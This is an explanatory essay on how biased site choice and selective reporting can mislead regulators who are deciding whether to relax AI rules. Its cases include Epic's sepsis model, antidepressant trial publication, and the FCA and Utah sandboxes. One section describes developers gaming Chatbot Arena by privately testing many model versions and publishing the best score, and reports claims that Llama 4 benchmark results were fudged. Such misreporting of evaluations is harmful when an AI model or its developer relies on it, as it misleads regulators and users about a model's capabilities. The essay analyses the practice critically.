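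If the developer ran a million uses at its ten clinics, it would expect about 180 harms, and the usual 95% range would be about 1.5 to 2.1 per 10,000 uses. The estimate would look very precise, but the range would exclude the true figure. The ten clinics left out of the pilot average 4.2 harms per 10,000 uses, so if the regulator lifts the rule for them because of the pilot, their harm rate will be more than twice the pilot's.

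### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. It needs urgent treatment, so hospitals try to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

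According to Epic's documents, the model's area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would result in 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

Hundreds of hospitals had the model by 2021, when researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as its first independent test. It was an external validation, meaning that people other than the developer tested the model on data from a place where it was not built. The researchers compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an accuracy of 0.63.

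The detailed results were worse than that figure suggests. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, about 1,700 people, at the alert threshold the hospital had adopted. That threshold was within Epic's recommended range. The model also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, about 7,000, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

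Michigan's patients were only part of the reason the sepsis tool performed worse there than Epic had reported. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after doctors had acted. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two analyses measured different things.

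Later research shows that the model's accuracy depends heavily on the hospital, even when the definition of sepsis stays the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition at four health systems and found that the accuracy of Epic's original model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A developer free to choose the site could have truthfully reported either figure. The sites where the model did worse were also fairly predictable, since very sick patients can look septic when they are not. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

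The alarm also did poorly in emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 visits in Houston. With a six-hour prediction window, the alarm caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers attributed much of the poor performance to their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than those Epic had probably used to develop the alarm. They may be right, but they did not report the alarm's accuracy for each group, and emergency departments differ from hospital wards in many other ways.

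A second Michigan study suggests why warnings came so late. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted every score during a stay. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect doctors' own suspicions. An alarm that mostly goes off after the doctor is already worried will help almost nobody, even if it looks accurate in the records.

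### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic responded that the researchers in the 2021 study had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. It said the researchers had also skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula. It also pointed out that even in Michigan's example, the model would probably have flagged 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

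The choice of threshold cannot explain the 0.63, because that measure covers every possible threshold. Raising the threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then have missed more. The 183 patients are a better argument for the alarm. They come to about one for every 38 alerts, which a hospital might accept for a disease this deadly if staff kept responding despite the other 37. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited research on about 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis. Deaths are the right outcome to measure, but the fall could have other causes, such as a wider push in the same hospitals to treat sepsis faster.

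In 2022 Epic released a revised model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the same four health systems and found accuracies of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results broadly supported the developer's figures. The revised model performed better than the original at every site.

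In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the sepsis model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. Its accuracy was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. Accuracy held up well on scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But under the definition the hospitals had used for training, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactic acid test, which is another sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

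A model with a good accuracy figure can still produce many false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an accuracy figure of 0.86 for the revised model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. When scores are counted separately, staff would get about 24 false alerts for every true one.

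The table collects the results. The researchers used different definitions and thresholds, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

| Who tested it | Version and setting | Accuracy | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Original | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| Michigan Medicine, 2021 | Original, one academic health system | 0.63 | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | Original, two county emergency departments | – | 8% within six hours |
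| Epic | Revised, three sites | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Wong and colleagues | Revised, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, nine hospitals in one system | 0.85–0.94 | 20% on the training definition |
| *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* | Revised | 0.86 per stay, 0.62 per score | 14.5% per stay, 4% per score |

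Dutta and colleagues think local training may explain why the revised model generalizes better across hospitals. If so, local training addresses the cause of site selection bias, because each hospital's model learns from that hospital's patients. But each hospital then has a slightly different model, so a good result at one is only indirect evidence about another. Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, to catch 60% of cases. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many of the patients it meant to catch.

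The external validations also have a site problem, because most come from large health systems with researchers who know how to train and test a model. A small hospital may do either badly or not at all. Dutta and colleagues offer some reassurance. In their study, the model scored 0.89 at two small hospitals, though these had only 102 cases of sepsis between them.

No health organisation had to stop using the original sepsis model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations used the revised model and more than 100 still used the original.

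### Choosing sites at random

If someone other than the developer draws the sites by lot, *S* has no systematic connection with *t*, so the expected bias is zero. In the 20-clinic example, a random draw of ten would include eight or more low-harm clinics only about 1% of the time. About 82% of draws would give a pilot result between 2.6 and 3.4 per 10,000, reasonably close to the true rate of 3.

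Opower's data support the same conclusion. Given how much savings varied between sites, ten sites drawn at random would typically have missed the average for all 111 by about 0.14 percentage points. The first ten to join missed it by 0.36. Allcott simulated random samples of every size and found that the earliest sites were a clearly worse guide to the overall average than a random sample until all but the last 10 to 30 sites had joined.

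Sites can refuse, however. The evaluators of a large federal job-training programme in the 1980s hoped to pick their sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed to take part. A regulator has more leverage because it can grant relief only if the chosen sites participate. A developer still cannot force a hospital to become its customer, so the regulator should at least ask who declined and why.

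Random choice is also risky when there are very few sites. If two clinics are drawn at random from the 20, there is a 24% chance that both are low-harm. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, argue that planners can do better by choosing sites deliberately. Using data from South Asia, they found large losses from basing policy on randomly chosen sites, or on those expected to show the largest effects, instead of the best-chosen ones. But identifying the best sites requires an economic model of how effects vary from place to place. If the developer supplies that model, it is again choosing its own sites, though indirectly.

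### Requiring difficult sites

A regulator can instead require some of the pilot to take place where the system is most likely to fail. If it knew which of the 20 clinics were high-harm, it could require five of each kind and get an average of exactly 3 per 10,000. It could also look at the two groups separately, since the average doesn't show how they differ, and lift the rule only for the low-harm clinics. The same reasoning applies to driverless cars that start out in dry cities with wide streets.

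Bouyamourn (2025), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, turns this idea into a procedure. The planner names a feared difference in advance, for example that the programme will reach poorer schools than the trial did, and an algorithm picks the sites that minimise the worst error that difference could cause. In simulations based on a Tennessee school experiment and a study of small loans in Morocco, the method did better than the alternatives. Those simulations assumed the kind of difference the method was designed to handle, so they show little about how it performs when the difference is one the planner did not foresee.

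The main weakness of any list of required sites is that it can miss difficulties nobody foresaw. Opower's first ten sites differed on features that seemed relevant, yet their results were still misleading. A sensible compromise is to group sites by foreseeable difficulties and then choose at random within each group, which gives some protection against the unforeseen ones.

Software is easier to test at a range of sites than drugs are. Mass General Brigham's silent test covered nearly 200,000 encounters in under six months and put no patient at risk, because clinicians did not see the scores. Developers could run similar tests at cancer centres and understaffed clinics before asking regulators to relax safety requirements. Such tests can show where the system makes errors, though not how staff will react to it.

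### Reweighting the results

Keeping the same sites and reweighting their results costs even less. Reweighting gives more weight to results from the kinds of site that the pilot under-represents. In the 20-clinic example, half of all clinics are high-harm, so the two high-harm clinics in the pilot would together get half the weight, and the estimate would be 3. Each of those two would carry a quarter of the weight, so a lucky month at either would distort the estimate. Reweighting could not have corrected the estimate if the pilot had included no high-harm clinics.

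The correction also works only if someone recorded the difference that affects harm. Suppose harm depends on whether a clinic keeps its medication lists up to date, but nobody recorded which clinics do. The regulator knows only that five of the 20 clinics are urban and 15 are rural, and that the pilot used five of each. In each group of five, four clinics had up-to-date lists and one did not, so both groups show 1.8 harms per 10,000. The regulator gives the rural results three-quarters of the weight and gets 1.8 again. The true rate across all 15 rural clinics is 3.4, because most of those with outdated lists stayed out of the pilot.

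Reweighting works only if, within each recorded group, the sites that joined have the same average effect as the sites that did not. Here, the average effect at the rural clinics that joined differed from the average effect at the other rural clinics.

Allcott had far better data than most regulators will have, but reweighting still failed to correct the forecast. He looked at 12 characteristics of the households and their neighbourhoods, and reweighted on those that clearly affected savings. The estimate for the later sites moved from 1.67% to 1.66%, but the actual figure was 1.26%. A second adjustment method did worse, predicting 1.92%. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites, and the later sites had more of them, so this method raised the forecast. Adjusting for heating was reasonable, but differences he had not captured lowered savings by more.

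Some of those differences, such as whether a company was run for profit, existed only between electricity companies and could not show up in household data. Even with company-level data for all 111 sites, Allcott could explain just under a third of the decline over time. Some of the rest may have depended more on when the trials ran than where, which would still be a problem for anyone relying on an early pilot. Corrections based on the company-level data were also unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and few AI pilots have that many.

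The World Bank's *Towards a more systematic approach to external validity* calls it "notoriously difficult" to measure every relevant characteristic. If one is missing, the resulting bias "cannot be diagnosed from the results of the experiment alone", as Bouyamourn notes. Detecting it requires testing a prediction at new sites, so a regulator offered reweighted results could ask the developer to forecast the harm rate at a few more randomly drawn sites, and wait for those results before relaxing requirements at the rest.

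## Unreported results in antidepressant trials

Allcott had the results of all 111 Opower sites, so he could show that the first ten were misleading. A regulator reading a pilot report usually has only the results the developer chose to send. Antidepressants are an exception. The FDA held the results of the trials companies ran to win approval, so researchers could compare the full set with the part that doctors read in journals.

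### The full record and the published one

A company that wants to use a trial to support a drug application must register the trial with the FDA and specify beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It must later submit the results of that planned analysis, along with raw data that FDA statisticians can check. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's reviews to examine 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

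The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug beat placebo on the main outcome named in advance, and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, they never published 22, published 11 as if they were positive, and published only three with their unfavourable results plainly stated. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%, when the true rate across all 74 trials was 51%.

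The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. An antidepressant's effect size is the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average scores, divided by the spread of patients' scores. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The published figure was higher for all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%.

More than half of the inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in published trials and 0.15 in unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way journals presented the published trials raised it to 0.41.

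All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They probably also counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials.

### Newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four drugs the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

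| | Older drugs (74 trials) | Newer drugs (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable trials | 36 | 15 |
| – reported plainly | 3 | 7 |
| – presented as favourable | 11 | 2 |
| – unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Nearly half of unfavourable trials were reported plainly, up from about a tenth. Inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, but relative inflation fell only from 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect to begin with.

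Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. Its two successful trials both appeared in journals, while five unsuccessful ones did not. The omission is partly defensible because both successful trials used 40 mg a day and the others mostly tested different doses. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation across the four drugs disappeared. But the FDA approves doses largely because they succeeded in trials, so counting only those doses tends to remove the failures. An AI developer could similarly leave out bad results because they came from an earlier version of its system. That may be reasonable, but the regulator needs to see the results to judge.

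### How unfavourable results disappear

The simplest way to leave a result unreported is to withhold the whole trial. A company can also publish the trial but switch its main outcome. In all 11 of the older trials that journals presented as favourable, the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit. Two articles gave that result less prominence than a more favourable one, and nine left it out.

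Switching is common in other fields too. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in their main outcome. Some of these changes may be innocent, but researchers do seem more likely to slant their reports when results are disappointing. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found a favourable slant in 14 of 22 cancer trials that missed their main outcome, compared with 9 of 46 that met it.

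Leaving dropouts out of the analysis can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. Twenty of the drug patients quit because of side effects, and none of those 20 recover. If the company analyses only the patients who finished, the recovery rate on the drug becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, against 50% on placebo. Excluding patients who abandon a conversation halfway could inflate an AI pilot's results in the same way.

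Changing how dropouts are treated can affect results more subtly. Two trials of desvenlafaxine, a newer antidepressant, found no significant benefit. The planned analysis carried forward the last score of anyone who left early. A journal article then combined the two trials and instead used a statistical model of patients' scores over time, which made the combined result significant. Many statisticians prefer that model, but anyone who chooses a method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the more favorable answer.

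Stopping a trial when the results look good also produces false successes. Suppose a company checks its results after each of five equal batches of patients, and stops as soon as it finds a difference that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. A useless drug would then appear to work about 14% of the time. Well-run trials correct for this by requiring stronger results to stop early. A developer that watches a live dashboard and decides each week whether to continue its pilot probably makes no such correction.

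A developer can even leave out part of a single incident, as the driverless-car company Cruise did when it described a crash to regulators.

### The best of eight pilots

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that is supposed to help patients renew their prescriptions on time, but has no effect. Each pilot compares 200 patients who have the assistant with 200 who do not, and half of all patients renew on time either way. The difference between the groups will vary by chance, with a standard error of:

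√(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The regulator accepts a pilot as a success if a useless product would do as well only 5% of the time. If a useless product goes through *k* independent pilots, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Pilots run | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average improvement in the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
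| 4 | 19% | 5 points |
| 8 | 34% | 7 points |
| 20 | 64% | 9 points |

A company that runs eight pilots and submits the best has about a one-in-three chance of passing. That pilot could be flawless, with randomly assigned patients and honest records, so the regulator would find nothing wrong even on close review. If the company had to submit all eight, the combined estimate would have a standard error of only 1.8 points and would probably be close to zero.

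In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem of unreported results the "file drawer problem." *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts the worst case he imagined, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance and the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

### Trials that the manufacturer pays for

In 2017 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers covering studies of drugs and devices generally. It found that company-sponsored studies reported results favouring the product tested 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Yet the company studies were no worse on most standard checks of method, and were better at concealing who had received which treatment. A regulator that checks only whether a developer's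 pilot followed good procedure could therefore miss a similar bias.

A more innocent explanation is that companies choose their questions well, since they have little reason to pay for a trial of a product they expect to fail. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) pointed out that skilled professionals tend to run industry trials, and he saw little evidence that these trials had flawed methods more often than others. He thought the main problems were missing studies, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of what to compare a drug with.

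*Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared GlaxoSmithKline's cancer trials with those of a publicly funded Canadian group. Missing company trials were not a concern, because GlaxoSmithKline had agreed to disclose all its results when it settled a lawsuit. The new treatment did significantly better in 42% of the company's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian ones. But about three-quarters of the company's comparisons concerned anti-nausea drugs, while nearly half of the Canadian ones measured survival. Among anti-nausea drugs alone, the effects were almost the same. The overall gap also disappeared over time. The choice of question therefore seems to explain much of the difference, though the company may have chosen easier questions rather than better ones.

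*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in one of the three with other funding. A drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, even after allowing for the fact that companies tended to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors.

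Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained almost none of this, although that estimate is imprecise. Unpublished trials explained about half of it under one set of assumptions and 90% under another. So the innocent explanation is partly right, but a large bias remains, and much of it probably comes from results that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Selective reporting in AI evaluations

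No regulator appears to hold a comparable archive of AI pilots, so the evidence for AI is less direct. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed 316 health-AI studies on the US government's trial registry that had finished before 2021. Within three years of finishing, 79% of the studies, and even 64% of the randomised trials, had disclosed no results in the registry or a journal.

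This does not show that the missing results were bad. Hospitals and universities sponsored most of the registered health-AI studies, and company studies reached journals about as often as theirs. The search could also have missed articles that did not give a registry number. AI may not be unusual either, since Maru and colleagues cite an older survey of a Spanish hospital where only 31% of clinical trials had reached journals within three years. But with so many results missing, the published ones could easily be unrepresentative.

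More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck alone could change a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

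Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. By the same arithmetic as in the pilot example, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, and releasing the best one would be sensible. But the winning score would still include some luck, which Meta could remove by testing the chosen version again on new votes. Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the test with identical copies is hard to dismiss.

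According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. A regulator that accepted such results would be approving a combination of abilities that no single model had.

Researchers in medical AI can also report results selectively. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for appendicitis in children, warns that researchers can emphasise whichever accuracy measure or division of the data looks best, and that those in this field hardly ever register their studies in advance. The review infers selective reporting from these conditions and from research on cancer models, rather than measuring it.

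### Remedies and their limits

Registering a study publicly before it starts lets outsiders know that it exists and what its main outcome is. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and Congress required it for many trials in 2007. Trials of the newer antidepressants provide some evidence that registration helps. Turner and colleagues list registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form. The six unpublished trials have no number listed, though they may date from before registration was normal. Oostrom also found that the sponsor's advantage was smaller after the journals' rule took effect.

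Registration does little if nobody follows it up. By the time of the 2022 study, US authorities had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results. All the health-AI studies with no disclosed results were registered, as were many of the trials that switched outcomes. Someone has to compare the final report with the original registry entry.

A fixed analysis plan makes that comparison possible because it specifies the main outcome, who counts as a participant, and when the study will stop. If another method turns out to be better than the planned one, the developer can report both analyses so that the regulator sees whether the change altered the result. But a plan cannot fix a poor choice of main outcome, such as an agreement rate.

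A regulator with the raw data can rerun the analysis and include participants whom the developer dropped. This takes skilled staff, and developers may object that the data are private or commercially sensitive, as they have when redacting outside reviews of frontier AI models. The regulator also cannot use raw data to find harms that nobody recorded.

Only an inventory of all studies deals with the best-of-eight problem, and it is harder to enforce for software than for drugs. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so people outside the company know about it. A developer can test an AI system on stored records in an afternoon, with no record outside its own logs. The regulator would have to define what counts as a study, include pilots in other states and earlier versions of the system, and check the list against contracts with clinics. Singh and colleagues propose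 that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

A regulator with a complete list of trials must still decide how much the failures count. The FDA knew about all seven vilazodone trials and approved the drug based on two. That may have been right, given the doses, but an AI regulator should decide how it will weigh mixed results before the pilots begin. It should also publish the whole list, since the FDA's knowledge of the five failures did not help doctors who relied on the journals.

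## Sandboxes for finance and legal services

Researchers could expose the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had made companies hand over all their results. A regulatory sandbox should give a regulator the same access, because the regulator supervises each trial from the start and can choose what data to collect. Two sandboxes that predate those in AI statutes have run long enough to show how regulators used this access. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one for financial products in 2016, and the Utah Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020.

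### Testing financial products in the UK

Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm applying with an automated investment advice app, for example, must show that the app is within the regulator's remit, genuinely innovative, good for consumers and ready to test, and that the firm needs support. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*, the FCA has accepted more than 200 firms from over 630 applications. It admitted firms in groups until 2021 and now accepts applications at any time.

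A firm accepted into the sandbox still needs authorisation. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the firm applies for a restricted authorisation that only lets it test the product as agreed. Testing normally lasts about six months, with a plan and safeguards in place, and an FCA case officer is the firm's main contact. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* describes how firms testing automated advice in that year often had qualified advisers check the software's output, and could then correct the algorithm. These checks protected customers, but they also meant that the tests measured software and advisers working together, as Utah's prescription pilot measured software and doctors working together.

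Within three months of finishing its test, the firm sends the FCA a final report on its results and what it learned. A firm with restricted authorisation then applies to have the restrictions removed. In a survey covered by Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*, participants found this exit stage the least clear. Many also had trouble finding customers willing to take part in a test.

### What the fundraising study measured

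The main study of the UK sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), examined whether participants raised more money. Firms entered at different times, so the study could compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change over the same period at firms that had not entered. Suppose entrants went from raising £1 million a year to £1.38 million, while the others went from £1 million to £1.2 million. The estimated effect of the sandbox would be a 15% increase, because £1.38 million is 15% more than £1.2 million.

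Firms that entered the sandbox raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% (for example, from 10% to 15%). They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found evidence that firms outside the sandbox benefited too.

The design accounts well for a general boom in financial technology, which would help both groups, but less well for the FCA's choice of firms that are ready to test a product with customers. A firm at that stage might have been about to raise money anyway.

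Even so, the funding result is a success by one of sandboxes' own standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), describes access to capital as a key objective of sandboxes. But funding, like survival and patents, reveals almost nothing about whether customers were harmed, because a product can make money by harming them. Suppose an app steers savers into a fund that charges 2% a year when an equally good one charges 0.2%. Someone with £10,000 pays an extra £180 in the first year and probably never notices, while investors see excellent revenue.

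The ScaleUp Institute's figure that 60% of firms that completed testing made "positive progress" measures commercial success, since it covers funding, partnerships, product launches and industry recognition. Some harms also take far longer than six months to appear. A trial of a pension product will normally end decades before its younger customers retire.

### Criticisms of the UK model

Ranchordás reports the criticism that sandbox firms are unrepresentative, and the FCA's entry rules support it. The FCA has accepted only about a third of applicants and looks for readiness and consumer benefit. According to Finextra, start-ups with no experience of financial regulation struggled more with authorisation. The firms that reach testing therefore probably have better compliance staff than the firms that would follow if the FCA relaxed a rule for everyone. Their customers are also unusual, because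 they agreed to try something that many others had declined.

Another criticism of financial sandboxes, raised by the American law professor Hilary Allen, is that they risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without corruption. A case officer who has spent six months helping a firm through its test will want it to succeed, and an agency whose sandbox other countries have copied will be reluctant to announce that the sandbox hurt people. The fundraising results raise a related worry that if investors treat admission to the sandbox as the FCA's endorsement, customers may do the same, though the FCA has only agreed to a test. These arguments rest on incentives, and the fundraising studies did not test for capture. But working closely with firms also lets a regulator notice problems that would never appear in a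 report.

Critics also complain that regulators share little of what they learn. Firms send their final reports to the FCA, but outsiders mostly get general lessons, such as CMS Law-Now's example of a firm that found more consumer demand than it expected. Without a full list of tests and results, nobody outside the FCA can tell whether the published successes are typical, just as doctors couldn't tell whether the published antidepressant trials were typical.

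Defenders reply that a sandbox exists to teach the regulator, not to prove that a product is safe. An official who watches software give financial advice can learn which rules get in the way and which checks catch mistakes. A few small tests may be enough for that. This is a good reason to run a sandbox, but it weakens any firm's claim that a completed test proves its product safe. It also makes secrecy harder to justify, because other regulators and firms cannot learn from results that are withheld from them.

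### Utah's risk tiers

The Utah Supreme Court designed its legal sandbox to answer the safety question directly. The court regulates lawyers in the state and runs the sandbox separately from the state AI office that signed the Doctronic agreement. LawNext's *In Historic Vote, Utah Supreme Court Approves Sweeping Changes in Legal Services* (2020) reports that the justices unanimously approved a two-year pilot. They extended it to seven years in 2021. The sandbox lets non-lawyers own legal businesses and lets trained non-lawyers or software provide legal services.

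The Utah Supreme Court set up its sandbox to help people who go without legal help. The founding order, reprinted in papers for a reform committee (Utah Supreme Court, 2025), cites a finding that 82% of lower-income Utahns' legal needs went unmet. The court therefore told a new Office of Legal Services Innovation to compare risk with the options people actually had, which often meant no lawyer. The office also had to set thresholds for acceptable harm and base its decisions on data. A firm that showed its harm rate was below the threshold could leave the sandbox with a licence. An AI regulator could reasonably copy these principles.

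The office sorts firms by how much a lawyer is involved. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (2025), by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, describes the current tiers. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the number of services a firm must complete before it can get an annual licence.

| Tier | Who does the legal work | Reports due | Services needed for a licence | 95% upper limit on harm if all were clean |
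|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Licensed lawyers, in a business that non-lawyers partly own, manage or share fees with | Every 3 months | 50 | 6% |
| Moderate | Non-lawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing quality | Monthly | 100 | 3% |
| High | Non-lawyers or software, with little or no continuing involvement by a lawyer | Monthly | 150 | 2% |

The programme began with four "risk" levels and later changed to three "innovation" levels, partly because "risk" sounded negative. The office still assumes that clients face more risk when lawyers are less involved, but the new name makes that harder for clients to see.

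Firms report every service, including its dates, what the client asked for and received, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. These reports are much more detailed than the agreement rate in Utah's prescription pilot. The court said in 2023 that analysts checked the data monthly for poor outcomes, disproportionate cost and mismatches between what clients wanted and what they got. But the office published the number of complaints per service as its safety figure, and others repeated it.

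### How the office counted complaints

According to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Activity Report* (2022), firms had provided 12,721 services and forwarded seven complaints by the end of 2021. Four involved one of the three harms the programme regulates: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary or inappropriate service. That is about one harm-related complaint for every 3,180 services.

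An earlier IAALS update put the figure at one in 1,500. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) put it at one in 8,468 in the evaluation's volume on outcomes.

| Date | Services to date | Harm-related complaints | Services per harm-related complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | about 3,000 | 2 | 1,500 |
| December 2021 | 12,721 | 4 | 3,180 |
| March 2023 | over 40,000 | 7 | about 5,700 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 9 | 8,468 |

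Rapid growth would produce some of the programme's apparent safety improvement from one count to the next even if quality never changed. Half of the services recorded by January 2024 dated from the previous 13 months. They were already included in the total, but many of their clients had not yet had time to discover a problem.

Counting services instead of people also makes the complaint rate look lower. By March 2023, about 24,000 clients had received the 40,000 services. Seven harm-related complaints amount to one for every 5,700 services, but one for every 3,400 clients.

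The totals are uncertain. Cornett and colleagues give 14 complaints of all kinds by January 2024, but their rate of one per 4,011 services implies 19. They also rank end-of-life planning as the most common type of service in December 2021, while the office's report for that month puts veterans' benefits first, with 43%. In early 2025 the office removed the archive of monthly reports from its website, which makes such discrepancies harder for outsiders to resolve.

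### What clients could not see

The office did set numerical harm thresholds, which the Doctronic agreement lacks. If no more than 10% of a firm's customers made harm-related complaints, the firm was "green" and faced no extra scrutiny. From 11% to 25% it was "yellow", and above 25% it was "red", which could lead to suspension. The office based these numbers on studies in which experts reviewed lawyers' work and typically found errors in a fifth to a quarter of cases.

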